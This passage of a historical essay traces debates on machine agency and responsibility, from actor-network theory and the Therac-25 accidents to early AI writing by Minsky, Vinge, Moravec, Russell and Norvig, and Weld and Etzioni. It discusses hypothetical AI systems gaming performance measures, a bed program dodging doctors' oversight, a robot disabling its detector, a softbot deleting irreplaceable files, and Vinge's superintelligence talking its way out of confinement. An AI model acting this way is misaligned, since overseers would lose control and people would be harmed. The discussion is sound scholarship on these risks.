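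Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, denied that they were bringing back naturalism or technical determinism. They wrote that they had never wanted to give a social explanation of anything, but wanted to explain society, of which things are a large part. They left it to the people they studied to settle who or what has intentions. Symmetry was a rule about the analyst's vocabulary, and they wrote that it "does not mean that we wish to extend intentionality to things".

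Callon's footnotes had made the same point six years earlier, so this was not a concession to critics. Critics who thought that actor-network theory gave scallops a will had misread it, but their mistake was understandable, since its proponents wrote that larvae "refuse" and that a spring is "on strike."

The reply still has a weakness. The hospital's staff and the vendor may eventually agree on whether the bed program intends anything, and a sociologist can learn a lot by watching them do so. But their agreement settles only what they attribute to the program, and they could all be wrong about whether it has an objective.

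In *On recalling ANT*, Latour (1999) looked back on these arguments and joked that four things were wrong with actor-network theory: the words "actor", "network" and "theory", and the hyphen. He called it "a very crude method to learn from the actors" and denied that it had ever been a theory of what the social is made of. By then he thought that people partly gain or lose subjectivity and intentionality through their connections with other things, rather than having them as fixed properties. On that view a machine might also acquire intentions, but he did not discuss a machine that had done so.

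### The bubble chamber's part and the physicist's

Andrew Pickering, a sociologist of physics then at the University of Illinois, agreed with Callon and Latour about the agency of things but not about the agency of people. In *The Mangle of Practice*, Pickering (1993) used the example of the bubble chamber, a detector that the physicist Donald Glaser invented at the University of Michigan.

In the early 1950s physicists were short of data on strange particles, which rarely appeared in their detectors. The usual detector was the cloud chamber, a tank of vapour in which droplets form along a passing particle's path. Glaser reasoned that a denser material would catch more of these events, since their number rises with the mass in the particles' way. He tried various liquids and solids but got no tracks. In 1952 he succeeded with a superheated liquid, which began to boil when he released the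 pressure, so that small bubbles marked the tracks.

He next wanted to use the chamber to study cosmic rays. They arrive at random, so he connected an electronic detector to trigger the chamber when one came through, but again got no tracks. He also tried triggering it on the faint plink of the first boiling. He eventually realized that the tracks disappeared before the chamber had time to expand, and he moved to particle accelerators, where the particles arrive at known times. There he built a chamber filled with liquid xenon, which showed no tracks until he added ethylene at the suggestion of colleagues at Los Alamos.

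Pickering calls each failure a resistance and each response an accommodation. He calls the whole process the mangle, after the old machine for squeezing water out of washing. The process changed Glaser as well as his apparatus. He had hoped to "save cosmic-ray physics" and with it a quiet way of working, with one graduate student and about $2,000 from his university, but the xenon chamber needed a team and some $25,000 in salaries alone.

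Pickering also used the story to answer Collins and Yearley. Glaser could not know in advance which arrangement would produce tracks, so a sociologist who follows the work as it happens is in no worse a position than he was. The sociologist can say that the material made a difference without relying on the explanation Glaser came up with afterwards.

Pickering then broke the symmetry between people and things, "with a thrill of transgression". People, he wrote, construct "goals that refer to presently nonexistent future states" and try to bring those states about. He saw no reason to think that DNA or televisions do this. Schaffer and the historian Steven Shapin told him that he therefore shouldn't speak of material agency, because agency implies intention. Pickering answered with a line from 1841 by William Whewell, who had listed men, horses, water, wind and steam as agencies that could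 do the same work. He also found an attempt to credit a catflap with intentions "brave and amusing, but not very persuasive". He kept to this position in his 1995 book of the same title.

Pickering is surely right about catflaps, but he also says that a resistance exists only in relation to what somebody wants. The chamber obstructed Glaser because of his goal, not because it had one of its own. A program that times its lists to escape the doctors' attention would obstruct them for a different reason, since its own search would have led it to that timing.

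But Pickering's description of a human goal also fits some machines that already existed. About twenty years earlier, Shakey's planning program held a description of a box in the next room while the box was still in this one, and it searched for actions that would move the box there. Pickering could fairly reply that a person had typed in the goal, and that Shakey never changed goals on its own as Glaser did. That difference is real, but it doesn't protect against harm. Wiener was worried about machines that are good at reaching a state somebody else described and never revise that goal.

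### Making a difference and pursuing an outcome

In these studies, "agency" means making a difference. Latour tests for it in a thought experiment by removing the door-closer and checking whether people then have to do something they didn't have to do before. By this test, hinges, currents and speed bumps all have agency. Showing that something pursues an outcome requires the harder test of blocking its usual method, as the hospital does when it forbids early discharge.

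Latour's last example passes the first test and clearly fails the second. It is a Berlin house key with a bit at each end, lent to him by Joerges, whom he thanks for letting him interview it. Once a tenant has unlocked the street door, she can't pull the key back out. She has to push it through the lock, step inside, shut the door and lock it behind her before she can remove the key. This makes a considerable difference to the tenants of Berlin. But if someone turns the key while the door is still open, the bolt sticks out and keeps the door from closing, so that, as Latour observes, even a dog can walk in. The lock works exactly as it did before, but the result is the opposite of what the blacksmith wanted.

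Actor-network theory is compatible with the idea of a machine that has its own objective. Latour says in a note that he does not try to reserve some abilities permanently for humans and others for nonhumans, so he is more open to the idea than Pickering or Joerges. His vocabulary could even describe such a machine quite well. Suppose the hospital forbids early discharge and the program turns ambulances away, then the hospital forbids that too and the program counts trolleys as beds. This is the same sequence as the lines, kerbs and blocks on the streets of Paris, except that the program now searches for the way around each obstacle. Lezaun quotes a definition by Akrich and Latour in which an action is "a list of performances through trials". Obstructing the program would be a trial in this sense, and its response would have to be listed as one of the performances.

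Callon and Latour never needed the idea of a machine as a goal-directed agent. In their cases, whenever a device failed, a person worked out what to do instead. They also had no special reason to look for exceptions, because their vocabulary counts a spring and a program that searches equally as actants. Lezaun reports a later complaint from within the field that the early studies made all their actors look the same.

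Latour did consider machines that seem to take on a life of their own, in a passage on *Frankenstein*. He called the autonomy of technology a "worn-out commonplace" of moralists who had never noticed "the throngs of humans necessary to keep a machine alive". He was right that machines need these people, and the bed program would stop within days without its electricians and programmers. But this dependence doesn't show that the program has no goal, just as an army's dependence on its cooks and drivers doesn't show that its general has no plan.

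## The dispute over responsibility inside technology studies, 1991–1996

When a machine hurts somebody, any of the many people in Latour's account might be responsible. In the early 1990s, scholars of technology argued over how to identify those who were, and over whether doing so was their job.

### What a gun can do

Rob Kling, of the University of California at Irvine, trained in AI before studying how offices and public agencies used computers. He thought sociologists should be able to tell people outside their field what a machine does. Woolgar's approach seemed to rule this out, because it treated every statement about a machine's powers as an account for sociologists to explain. The two sides argued about this in the journal *Science, Technology, & Human Values* in 1991 and 1992, using a gun as their test case. Kling remarked that it is much harder to kill a platoon of soldiers with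 a dozen roses than with well-aimed bullets.

Keith Grint and Woolgar took up the example because it looked like the worst possible case for them. In their reply, *Computers, Guns, and Roses*, they asked what is social about being shot. They argued that people know a gun's power only through accounts of it, such as a maker's specification or a pathologist's report, though they didn't claim that bullets are harmless. In their view, an analyst who says what the gun "really" did has picked one of these accounts and stopped asking how it came to be accepted. Kling answered in *When Gunfire Shatters Bone* that they were reducing everything to social relationships.

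In *Artifacts as Social Agents*, Brey (2005) separates two arguments that constructivists, who explain technologies by how people interpret them, use in such disputes. The first is that people could learn to see an artifact differently, which would end its apparent power over them. This is sometimes true, as when someone wrongly believes she can't fit through a doorway. The second is that analysts also see the artifact through interpretations, so they can't reliably separate its real properties from those that people have read into it. Brey replies that there is little to gain from doubting that a low bridge will block a tall bus. Woolgar had already rejected such appeals to the obvious in 1991, writing that "our recourse to self-evidence merely buys into one current definition".

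Woolgar's caution applies better to some statements about guns than to others. Suppose a gunman shoots a man in the leg, and three weeks later the man dies of an infection he caught in hospital. A coroner has to decide whether the gunman killed him, and lawyers may dispute the decision for years. But the man's thighbone was broken whatever they decide. Kling needed only the broken bone to show that a gun can injure someone, and showing this doesn't make the gun responsible for anything.

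### Winner's charge and the replies

In *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty*, Winner (1993) attacked the constructivists more broadly. A black box is a device that people use without knowing what goes on inside it. Constructivists opened such boxes by studying the disputes behind a design. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, for example, had explained the modern bicycle's design by studying the groups who cared about earlier models. Athletic young men found the high-wheeled bicycle thrilling, while many other people found it dangerous, and the dispute ended when a different design won most of them over.

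Winner granted that these studies were careful and showed that designers had choices. But he complained that the constructivists stopped once the design was settled and said little about how it then affected people's lives. They also tended to study the groups that had a say in the design. A historian could explain every feature of the tomato harvester from interviews with breeders, engineers and growers, and never come across the pickers who lost their jobs. Winner thought the constructivists also neglected the deeper economic and cultural patterns that keep favouring the same people. Worst of all, in his view, they would not say whether a technology was good or bad, so they had nothing to offer anyone who had to decide about it.

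Mark Elam replied in the same journal in 1994, with a title about laying Winner's fears to rest. Bijker defended constructivist history as political because it shows "that things could have been otherwise" (quoted in Brey). People who learn that a design was a choice can campaign for another one. This is a good answer where the design is still open, but Brey thinks it relies too much on technology being malleable. For example, two people may find a way to share a kitchen built for one cook, but the same kitchen has no room for twenty, however they think about it.

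Pinch later answered a similar complaint from the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. In *On making infrastructure visible* (2009), he denied that his approach had ever ignored the effects of things on people. He wrote that he and Bijker could hardly have written about bicycles without knowing that bumps in the road jolt the rider, but that they were selective and saw no need to stress effects that everybody took for granted. This rebuts the idea that constructivists think machines have no effects, but it doesn't answer Winner's complaint, which was about the effects they selected. Winner later found support on the economic patterns too. *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002), an article in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, concluded that the approach had contributed little to explaining how social structures influence technology.

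Pinch also tells a story that Winner could have used. He attended a planning meeting in Ithaca, New York, where a rabbi asked permission to adapt telephone poles and power lines into an *eruv*, a symbolic boundary within which Orthodox Jews may carry things on the Sabbath. Pinch saw this as a fine example of one set of wires having two meanings. His wife, a sociologist then working in Israel, was surprised that he had sat taking notes for a paper instead of opposing what she considered a political wall. Whether or not she was right, the committee had to vote on the request, and its members could not have decided how to vote just by knowing that the wires had two meanings.

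### Why nobody steps forward

Other scholars assigned responsibility while this argument was still going on. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum published articles on computing and accountability in 1994 and 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to those articles and explains that she started from Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame. A person is to blame for a harm if he caused it and was at fault in what he did. He is accountable if he steps forward to answer for it. Nissenbaum thought four barriers were making it less likely that anyone would do so.

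She called one of them the problem of many hands. In a software company, nobody makes all the decisions about a program. Separate teams write its parts, the parts rely on programs from other companies, and the fault may be in the hardware or in its connection to the code. So even people who honestly want to know who caused a harm may fail to find out.

Another barrier is the habit of treating errors as "bugs", natural hazards that nobody could have avoided. Nissenbaum wrote that people accept them as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Cooper and colleagues add that the errors considered unavoidable change over time. Once programmers have a tool that catches a certain kind of error, leaving that error in a program becomes negligence.

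People also blame the computer, especially when it does work once done by someone they would have blamed. Once they have one explanation, they stop looking for others. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet is one of the causes, as Kling had insisted, but it has no intentions and can't be at fault.

The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim ownership of their programs but use the licence to disclaim responsibility for what the programs do. Nissenbaum wanted strict liability for some kinds of software, which would make the producer pay for harm without proof of negligence. This is a practical answer to the problem of many hands, since a court would not need to find the careless programmer. However, it is only part of what she wanted, since a company can pay without explaining what happened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia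 of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, which mainly concerns who must pay compensation.

### Students who blamed the computer

Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn gave the fullest argument of the period against blaming computers in their 1992 article *Human Agency and Responsible Computing*. They held that a moral agent must be capable of intentions, and that computers, given their materials and structure, have none. They therefore objected to designs that leave people merely carrying out a computer's decisions, and to designs that present the computer as a person. They feared that if a hospital relied for long enough on APACHE, a program that helped doctors judge when further intensive care was pointless, doctors might find it hard to go against its advice.

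Weckert's *Computer Ethics* (2007) reprints both this article and Wiener's 1960 warning about machines with the wrong purpose. The two arguments are compatible because Wiener's does not depend on machines having a will.

Friedman also wanted to know whether people who blame computers mean it. For *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 computer science students, average age 23, at a Californian university. All were men, because too few women were enrolled to include equal numbers as the researchers had hoped. Seventy-nine per cent said that computers make decisions, 45 per cent said that computers have intentions, and 83 per cent said at least one of these. Every student who thought computers make decisions also said that they do so differently from people.

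The students then considered two cases of computer error. In one, a computer gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, a computer rejected a qualified job applicant. Each case came in three versions: one with no human involvement, one with a low-ranking operator such as a hospital orderly, and one with an expert in charge such as the attending physician. On average, 21 per cent of the 29 students, or about six people, consistently blamed the computer. The researchers found no significant difference between the versions, but with so few students they could easily have missed a difference.

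The students' reasons are more informative than the percentage. When they blamed the computer, 96 per cent of their reasons referred to its part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, 80 per cent of their reasons referred to a failure to meet reasonable standards, such as negligence. In Feinberg's terms, they had identified the computer as a cause without finding it at fault. Friedman and Millett concluded that some students held computers morally responsible, but these students may have meant little more than a driver does when he blames his brakes. The researchers also advised designers to make clear to users that a person, not the computer, is responsible for the consequences of using it, which is sound advice on either reading.

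### The Therac-25

The radiation case closely resembled earlier accidents involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and three of them died from the effects. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

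Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, made the Therac-25. The machine could treat shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing an electron beam about a hundred times stronger at a target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the beam hit the patient at nearly full strength. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had separate circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. In the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software to prevent it.

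On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return through the remaining entries, all within eight seconds. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and checked for corrections only at the start. One part of the program therefore moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the X-ray settings, and nothing in the software compared the two.

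The machine stopped and the screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The screen also showed a dose of only 6 units, instead of the 202 the operator had entered, because the actual dose had overwhelmed the instrument that measured it. She pressed "P" to proceed, as she often did when the machine paused. The patient was already getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. She couldn't see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

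AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault and suggested an electrical problem. The clinic found no electrical problem and put the machine back into use. Four days later the same operator made the same correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then practised the keystrokes with her until he was fast enough to reproduce Malfunction 54 at will.

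Leveson and Turner warned that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake. A reader can use their evidence to divide the fault roughly as follows.

| Who | Part in the accidents | What counts in their favour |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer | Wrote a program whose parts could disagree without any check | Worked alone, and AECL relied on his code for safety |
| AECL's managers and engineers | Left out hardware interlocks, ignored software errors in the 1983 safety analysis, and told hospitals that overdoses were impossible | Could not reproduce the early faults |
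| Operators | Restarted the machine after errors they didn't understand | Had learned that an overdose was virtually impossible, and saw harmless errors constantly |
| Hospitals | In Tyler, treated a patient whom the operator couldn't see or hear | Had AECL's word that there had been no similar accidents |
| Regulators | Allowed the machine onto the market without a full review, and didn't enforce changes in time | Often heard nothing, because American hospitals had no duty to report accidents |

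AECL bears the most responsibility, because it could change the machine and was in the best position to connect the reports. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a faulty switch and announced that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, though it admitted it was not sure of the cause. An independent consultant and Canada's radiation bureau both asked for a separate check on the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious burn the following winter, AECL replied that its machine could not have caused it.

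Nissenbaum used this case, and all four of her barriers appear in it. For example, AECL claimed proprietary rights over the software, and in one lawsuit none of the employees who testified could say anything about the programmer's education or experience. Leveson adds in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so much about how AECL developed the software remains unknown.

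The machine had no objective that the overdoses served. After the Tyler accidents, AECL told hospitals to take the cap off the "up" key and tape over the contacts, so that nobody could repeat the fatal correction. Nine months later, in Yakima, another patient received an overdose through a different error, which had been in the program all along. To mark that the turntable's position still needed checking, the program added one to a counter that could go no higher than 255. On every 256th pass the counter returned to zero, which meant that no check was needed, and the operator happened to give his command at that moment. Blocking the Tyler error had not made this one more likely, whereas the hospital's bed program would find its way around the obstacle if managers forbade early discharge. Leveson and Turner rightly used quotation marks when they wrote that the software "lied" about the dose.

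The accidents also provide a better test of Kling's argument than roses do. The Therac-20 contained the same software error as the machine in Tyler. At the University of Chicago, students learning to use a Therac-20 made odd corrections on the keyboard and kept blowing its fuses. The staff considered this a nuisance and for a long time did not know the cause. Nobody was burned, because the protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, even though no one at the hospital could have correctly explained what the circuits were preventing.

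### Who should answer

A sociologist could explain a good deal about these accidents without giving a verdict. When the first victim, in Marietta, Georgia, told the technician "You burned me", the technician replied that this was not possible. Woolgar's method is well suited to explaining why people believed AECL's account of the machine over a patient's account of her own shoulder. That belief did harm, because her doctors sent her back for more treatment on the same machine. But a sociologist who gives no verdict cannot say that the patient was right, and someone has to say so before anyone owes her an explanation.

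An actor-network study would trace the accident through everything that contributed to it, including the "P" key and the unplugged monitor. Lilley, in *The "Human-Machine" Schism in STS with Implications for Software Accountability*, calls the result distributive accountability and contrasts it with Collins's view that people are moral agents and machines are not. Tracing the network is the better way to find causes, and would have stopped AECL from settling on a single faulty switch. It is less useful for assigning fault. The turntable and the managers were both causes, but only the managers could have decided to install an interlock. Leveson and Turner listed as many causes, and then said what manufacturers, users and governments should each do differently.

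Blaming an individual is easiest to understand, and sometimes it is right. If an engineer at AECL knew about the Hamilton overdose when he told Hager that there had been no others, he bears some responsibility, whatever his employer's procedures were. Blaming the programmer is less satisfactory, because AECL could have replaced him with a better one and still sold a machine in which a single software error could kill.

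An institution can be held to decisions that no single employee made, such as leaving software out of a safety analysis. It also has money, and it still exists after the programmer has left. The families and patients who sued AECL therefore sued the right party. But at least three of the lawsuits ended in out-of-court settlements, which compensated people without making AECL explain itself at a trial.

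Winner would also have looked to the public that lets such machines into use. American law allowed the Therac-25 onto the market because AECL could present it as substantially equivalent to products already on sale, and it did not require hospitals to report accidents. A government study later found that regulators heard about fewer than one in a hundred of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures involving medical devices in hospitals. A patient can't sue the electorate, and holding everyone responsible can become an excuse for AECL. But neither AECL nor a hospital physicist could have changed the reporting law nationwide, as Congress did in 1990 when it required hospitals to report such incidents to the manufacturer and the regulator.

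## What AI researchers wrote about machines with goals, 1984–1995

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a few computer scientists wrote about machines that, unlike the Therac-25, pursue goals. They published in places ranging from the back of a science-fiction book to the main American AI conference.

### Minsky on getting what one wished for

Vinge's science-fiction novella *True Names* (1981) described people who have adventures in a simulated world while their bodies sit plugged into a computer network. In an afterword to the novella's November reissue, Marvin Minsky (1984) predicted that programmers would stop spelling out procedures step by step. They would express their intentions in words, gestures or examples, and large programs that understood intentions would write the code.

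Minsky looked forward to this but thought it dangerous to let a servant, whether human or program, choose the means. The more methods the servant can choose from, the more ways it has to misread the goal, and the person who set the goal may find out too late. Minsky mentioned *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

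Minsky also didn't believe that minds contain pure wishes waiting to be put into words. He thought a programmer who tells himself that he knows what he wants and just can't express it clearly is deceiving himself. If Minsky was right, Wiener's advice to make sure of the purpose before putting it into the machine is harder to follow than it sounds. The hospital's managers may want short waits on the day the league table comes out and careful discharges the week after a patient dies, without a settled view of how to trade one against the other.

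Minsky's "ultimate risk" was a goal-achieving program that makes itself more powerful by learning and improving its own methods. He expected people to be tempted to build one partly to avoid the effort of working out what they want. He wrote that "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for such a program to put its goals ahead of ours.

So for Minsky the danger comes from the machine's goals and grows with its power. He didn't explain how the accident would happen, and took his examples from fiction. In most of them, the machine has a goal that people might approve of in outline, such as protecting humanity, and pursues it against their will. Edge's *Defining Intelligence*, an interview with the AI researcher Stuart Russell, credits Minsky with a simpler example. A sufficiently intelligent machine, asked for as many digits of pi as possible, would turn the whole planet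 into equipment for calculating them. This example doesn't depend on an accident, because more equipment would always help the machine calculate more digits.

### Moravec's successors

Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would succeed humanity. Kirkus Reviews quotes his forecast that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years.

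Moravec's argument was about evolution. People pass on both genes and culture, and they store more and more of their culture in books and computers. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will no longer need human bodies to carry it. At that point, he wrote, "our DNA will find itself out of a job". In this argument, people lose out through competition even if the robots have no hostile aim, partly because culture changes much faster than genes do.

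Moravec didn't regard this as a disaster. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he later called the machines our progeny and advised people "to bow out when we can no longer contribute". He thought people could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first, supported by "tame" superintelligences. But whether anyone gets this retirement depends on the machines' goals, which evolution alone doesn't determine. Even a robot that outperformed people at every job could leave them enough to live on.

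*Mind Children* also sketches how to give a robot something like a goal. Leithauser (1989) quotes the passage in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*. In Moravec's design, any part of the robot can send two kinds of message, which he called pleasure and pain. Pain tends to interrupt whatever the robot is doing, and pleasure makes it more likely to continue. If a large, dangerous robot has a detector that sends pain when a human is near, the robot will come to avoid people and injure fewer of them.

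Leithauser objected that Moravec soon dropped the quotation marks around "pleasure" and "pain" and wrote as if robots experienced them the same way we do. Whether robots feel pain doesn't affect the scheme's safety, because the robot keeps its distance either way. But the scheme is safe only if the robot has no easier way to stop the signal. A robot that learned well enough might discover that covering the detector works as well as backing away, and it would then be dangerous because the signal would no longer keep it at a distance.

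### Vinge on speed and competition

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, made his case in nonfiction in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA symposium. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He said it might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He called its arrival the Singularity because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would fail beyond that point.

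Speed is central to Vinge's paper. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Vinge expected machines to outpace people in the same way, and then to design still faster successors, as Good had suggested.

Vernor Vinge argued that locking up a machine of superhuman intelligence would not work, because it could think much faster than its keepers. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years, he wrote, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time, so they would have a few minutes to notice anything wrong.

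Vinge's thought experiment works because readers imagine themselves in the house and want to get out, but he gave no reason why a machine would want to. A program that answers questions about chemistry could think a million times faster than its keepers and never try to escape. The argument requires the machine to have a goal that freedom would serve, as fewer overrides by doctors serve the bed program's objective. Later writers on machine drives tried to supply such a goal.

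Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would lead people to favour the dangerous version. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because each would worry that somebody else would get there first. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he wrote. By this reasoning, every laboratory could excuse its work by saying that somebody else would otherwise do it, an argument Weizenbaum had called a rationalisation eight years earlier. Vinge did allow that people could still influence how the Singularity began.

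He had hoped that improving human minds would be safer than building new ones, but ended up unsure. He reasoned that millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be more benign. This is the only place where he looked closely at what goals a superhuman mind might have, and the goals that worried him were those it would inherit from humans.

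### The textbook agent

None of these three writers defined a goal. Russell and Peter Norvig came closer in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995). Its second chapter, "Intelligent Agents," defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as hands or motors. A percept is what the agent perceives at one moment, and its percept sequence is everything it has perceived so far. A performance measure is the criterion for how successful the agent has been.

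Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides based on the book, writes the agent's behaviour as a function:

f : P* → A

P is the set of possible percepts, P* the set of all sequences of them, and A the set of actions. The function f gives an action for every history the agent might have. Russell and Norvig's ideal rational agent takes whichever action it expects to do best by the performance measure, given its percepts and built-in knowledge. If p is the percept sequence, K the knowledge and M the score, this becomes:

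f(p) = the action a in A that maximises E[M | p, K, a]

E stands for the expected value, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities. An agent can therefore act rationally and still be unlucky. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is crushed by a cargo door from a passing airliner. He acted rationally because he could not have foreseen the door falling.

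In a footnote to chapter 2 of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig warn people who set performance measures that "you often get what you ask for". If a cleaning agent is scored on the amount of dirt it picks up, a clever one will bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up.

Suppose the floor has 100 grams of dirt on it. The agent can clean it, or first fetch another 400 grams from the garden. If it fetches the extra dirt, there is a 20 per cent chance that its bag will burst and leave 200 grams on the floor.

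| Action | Dirt picked up | Dirt left on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the floor | 100 g | 0 g |
| Fetch dirt, then clean (bag holds, probability 0.8) | 500 g | 0 g |
| Fetch dirt, then clean (bag bursts, probability 0.2) | 300 g | 200 g |
| Fetch dirt, then clean (expected value) | 460 g | 40 g |

An agent that maximises the dirt it picks up will go to the garden, because that plan scores 460 and plain cleaning scores 100. It would go even if the bag burst every time, since the garden plan would still score 300. An agent scored on how little dirt remains would stay indoors. The owner could instead subtract whatever dirt the agent carries in, which reduces the garden plan's score to 60 and makes plain cleaning the better choice. But then the agent might tip over a flowerpot, because that soil was already in the house and would not be subtracted.

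Russell and Norvig point out that the owner cares about how clean the floor is, but that weighing dirt is easier. The hospital counts hours of waiting for a similar reason. Russell and Norvig's definition also includes the people who choose the measure, as "some authority" that imposes it from outside. A scholar of technology would want to know which authority this was and what it gained, but they go on to explain how agents work.

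In the chapter, Russell and Norvig describe the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. Even a clock can count as a simple agent. An agent also doesn't need to contain its goal. A calculator that finds square roots performs well without any internal representation of the measure used to judge it.

Russell and Norvig (1995) distinguish types of agent by how the agents choose actions. A simple reflex agent follows rules, such as braking when the car in front brakes. A goal-based agent works out what its actions will lead to, so it can adjust its braking when it starts to rain, or drive somewhere new when given another destination. A utility-based agent can also compare how good different results are and trade speed against safety. The dung beetle shows what happens without this flexibility. It plugs its nest with a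 ball of dung, and if somebody takes the ball away on the journey, it still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. A hospital bed program that applies a four-day rule resembles the beetle. One that finds another way to shorten waits when the hospital forbids early discharge is at least goal-based.

### A program told to free disk space

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington were building "softbots", software robots that carry out a user's requests on a computer. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which a robot must not harm a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one example, a user tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole and leaves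 its steamroller in the middle of a busy highway.

Both machines followed their instructions. Weld and Etzioni wanted a way to rule out such plans without listing everything the user values and how much. A full utility function could in principle rule them out, but the agent might then have to compare every possible plan to find the best. Their own agent would accept any plan that met the goal and broke no constraint.

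They proposed two kinds of constraint. The agent must never break a *dont-disturb* constraint, even to obey an order. Let W₀ describe the world before the agent starts, Wⱼ the world after its jth action, and C the condition to protect. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j:

if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wⱼ

This applies separately to each file, or whatever else C is about. To protect documents, the user can make C "this is on tape or it still exists as a file". Suppose the planner considers deleting paper.tex. It works out that this would break the constraint if the file isn't on tape. Weld and Etzioni gave it four possible responses:

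- If the harmful effect is already true at the start, the planner can ignore it. That doesn't help here, because the file exists.
- If the effect happens only under some condition, it can prevent the condition. Deletion has no such condition.
- It can make the effect harmless, in this case by copying the file to tape.
- Otherwise it must reject the action and look for another.

The weaker *restore* constraint covers things the agent may disturb but should put back. If G is the user's goal and Wₙ the world at the end of the plan, the plan satisfies restore(C) if:

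if C holds in W₀, then C holds in Wₙ, or G requires C to be false

A softbot (software robot) searching old mail may uncompress the files but should compress them again afterward. Unlike a dont-disturb constraint, this requirement gives way to the user's goal. The planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal, then adds whatever cleanup steps it can.

A dont-disturb constraint protects only what someone thought to write down. If a softbot could overwrite files with empty ones, it could free space by emptying paper.tex without violating the constraint, because the file would still exist. The constraint also allows no trade-offs. If a full disk were about to stop the hospital's records system, the softbot would let it stop rather than delete one old memo. And the constraint protects only what was true at the start, which spares the agent from repairing other people's mistakes but causes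 trouble if anyone else is using the computer. A document that a colleague creates five minutes later was neither a file nor on tape at the start, so it isn't protected. Weld and Etzioni had excluded such cases by assuming that the agent knows everything relevant and causes every change itself. They called relaxing these assumptions the most important remaining problem.

Restore constraints work best when actions are easy to undo. Weld and Etzioni admitted that their planner might choose a method that left a mess nothing could clean up, and never go back to a tidy method it had passed over. They had not met this problem in the cases they tried, which involved settings such as computer file systems and kitchens. Fewer actions are reversible in a hospital, where readmitting a patient who was discharged too early doesn't undo the relapse.

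In "The First Law of Robotics" (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni were cautious about the part of Asimov's law that forbids allowing harm through inaction. A softbot, or software agent, that tried to prevent all harm might spend all its time looking for danger and never do its assigned work. They also expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying.

The danger in this paper comes entirely from the softbot's goals and the means it uses to achieve them. The softbot competes with nobody, does not try to avoid correction, and need not be especially fast. The paper also implies a division of responsibility in which users state what they want protected and designers must build a planner that respects it. When a file disappears, someone can at least check whether the user omitted the constraint or the planner violated it.

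### How central these writings were

The idea of a rational agent was close to the centre of AI. Russell says in the Edge interview that existing textbooks treated search, language and game playing as separate subjects, and that he wanted one framework for all of them. In June 1996, 18 researchers met at MIT to set out directions for the field. Their report, *Strategic Directions in Artificial Intelligence*, by Doyle, Dean and colleagues, included building robots and modelling rationality among its broad themes. It divided current research into ten areas, none of which was about preventing harm or keeping control of agents. The list, partly borrowed from one that Weld and others had published the year before, suggests that safety was not yet a speciality, although work on it could fall under another area, as Weld and Etzioni's paper would under planning.

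Weld and Etzioni presented their paper at the 1994 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, so the field's leading researchers almost certainly knew of it. They called it a "call to arms", which suggests that few researchers were already working on the problem, though some were working on similar questions. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke 1993), published in the magazine *IEEE Computer*, discussed what the laws implied for information technology. Gordon (2011) answered Weld and Etzioni directly in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, first published in 2000. Her agents learn, so a safe plan may become unsafe. She proved that certain kinds of learning can't break certain kinds of constraint, and found fast ways to recheck a plan after other kinds of learning.

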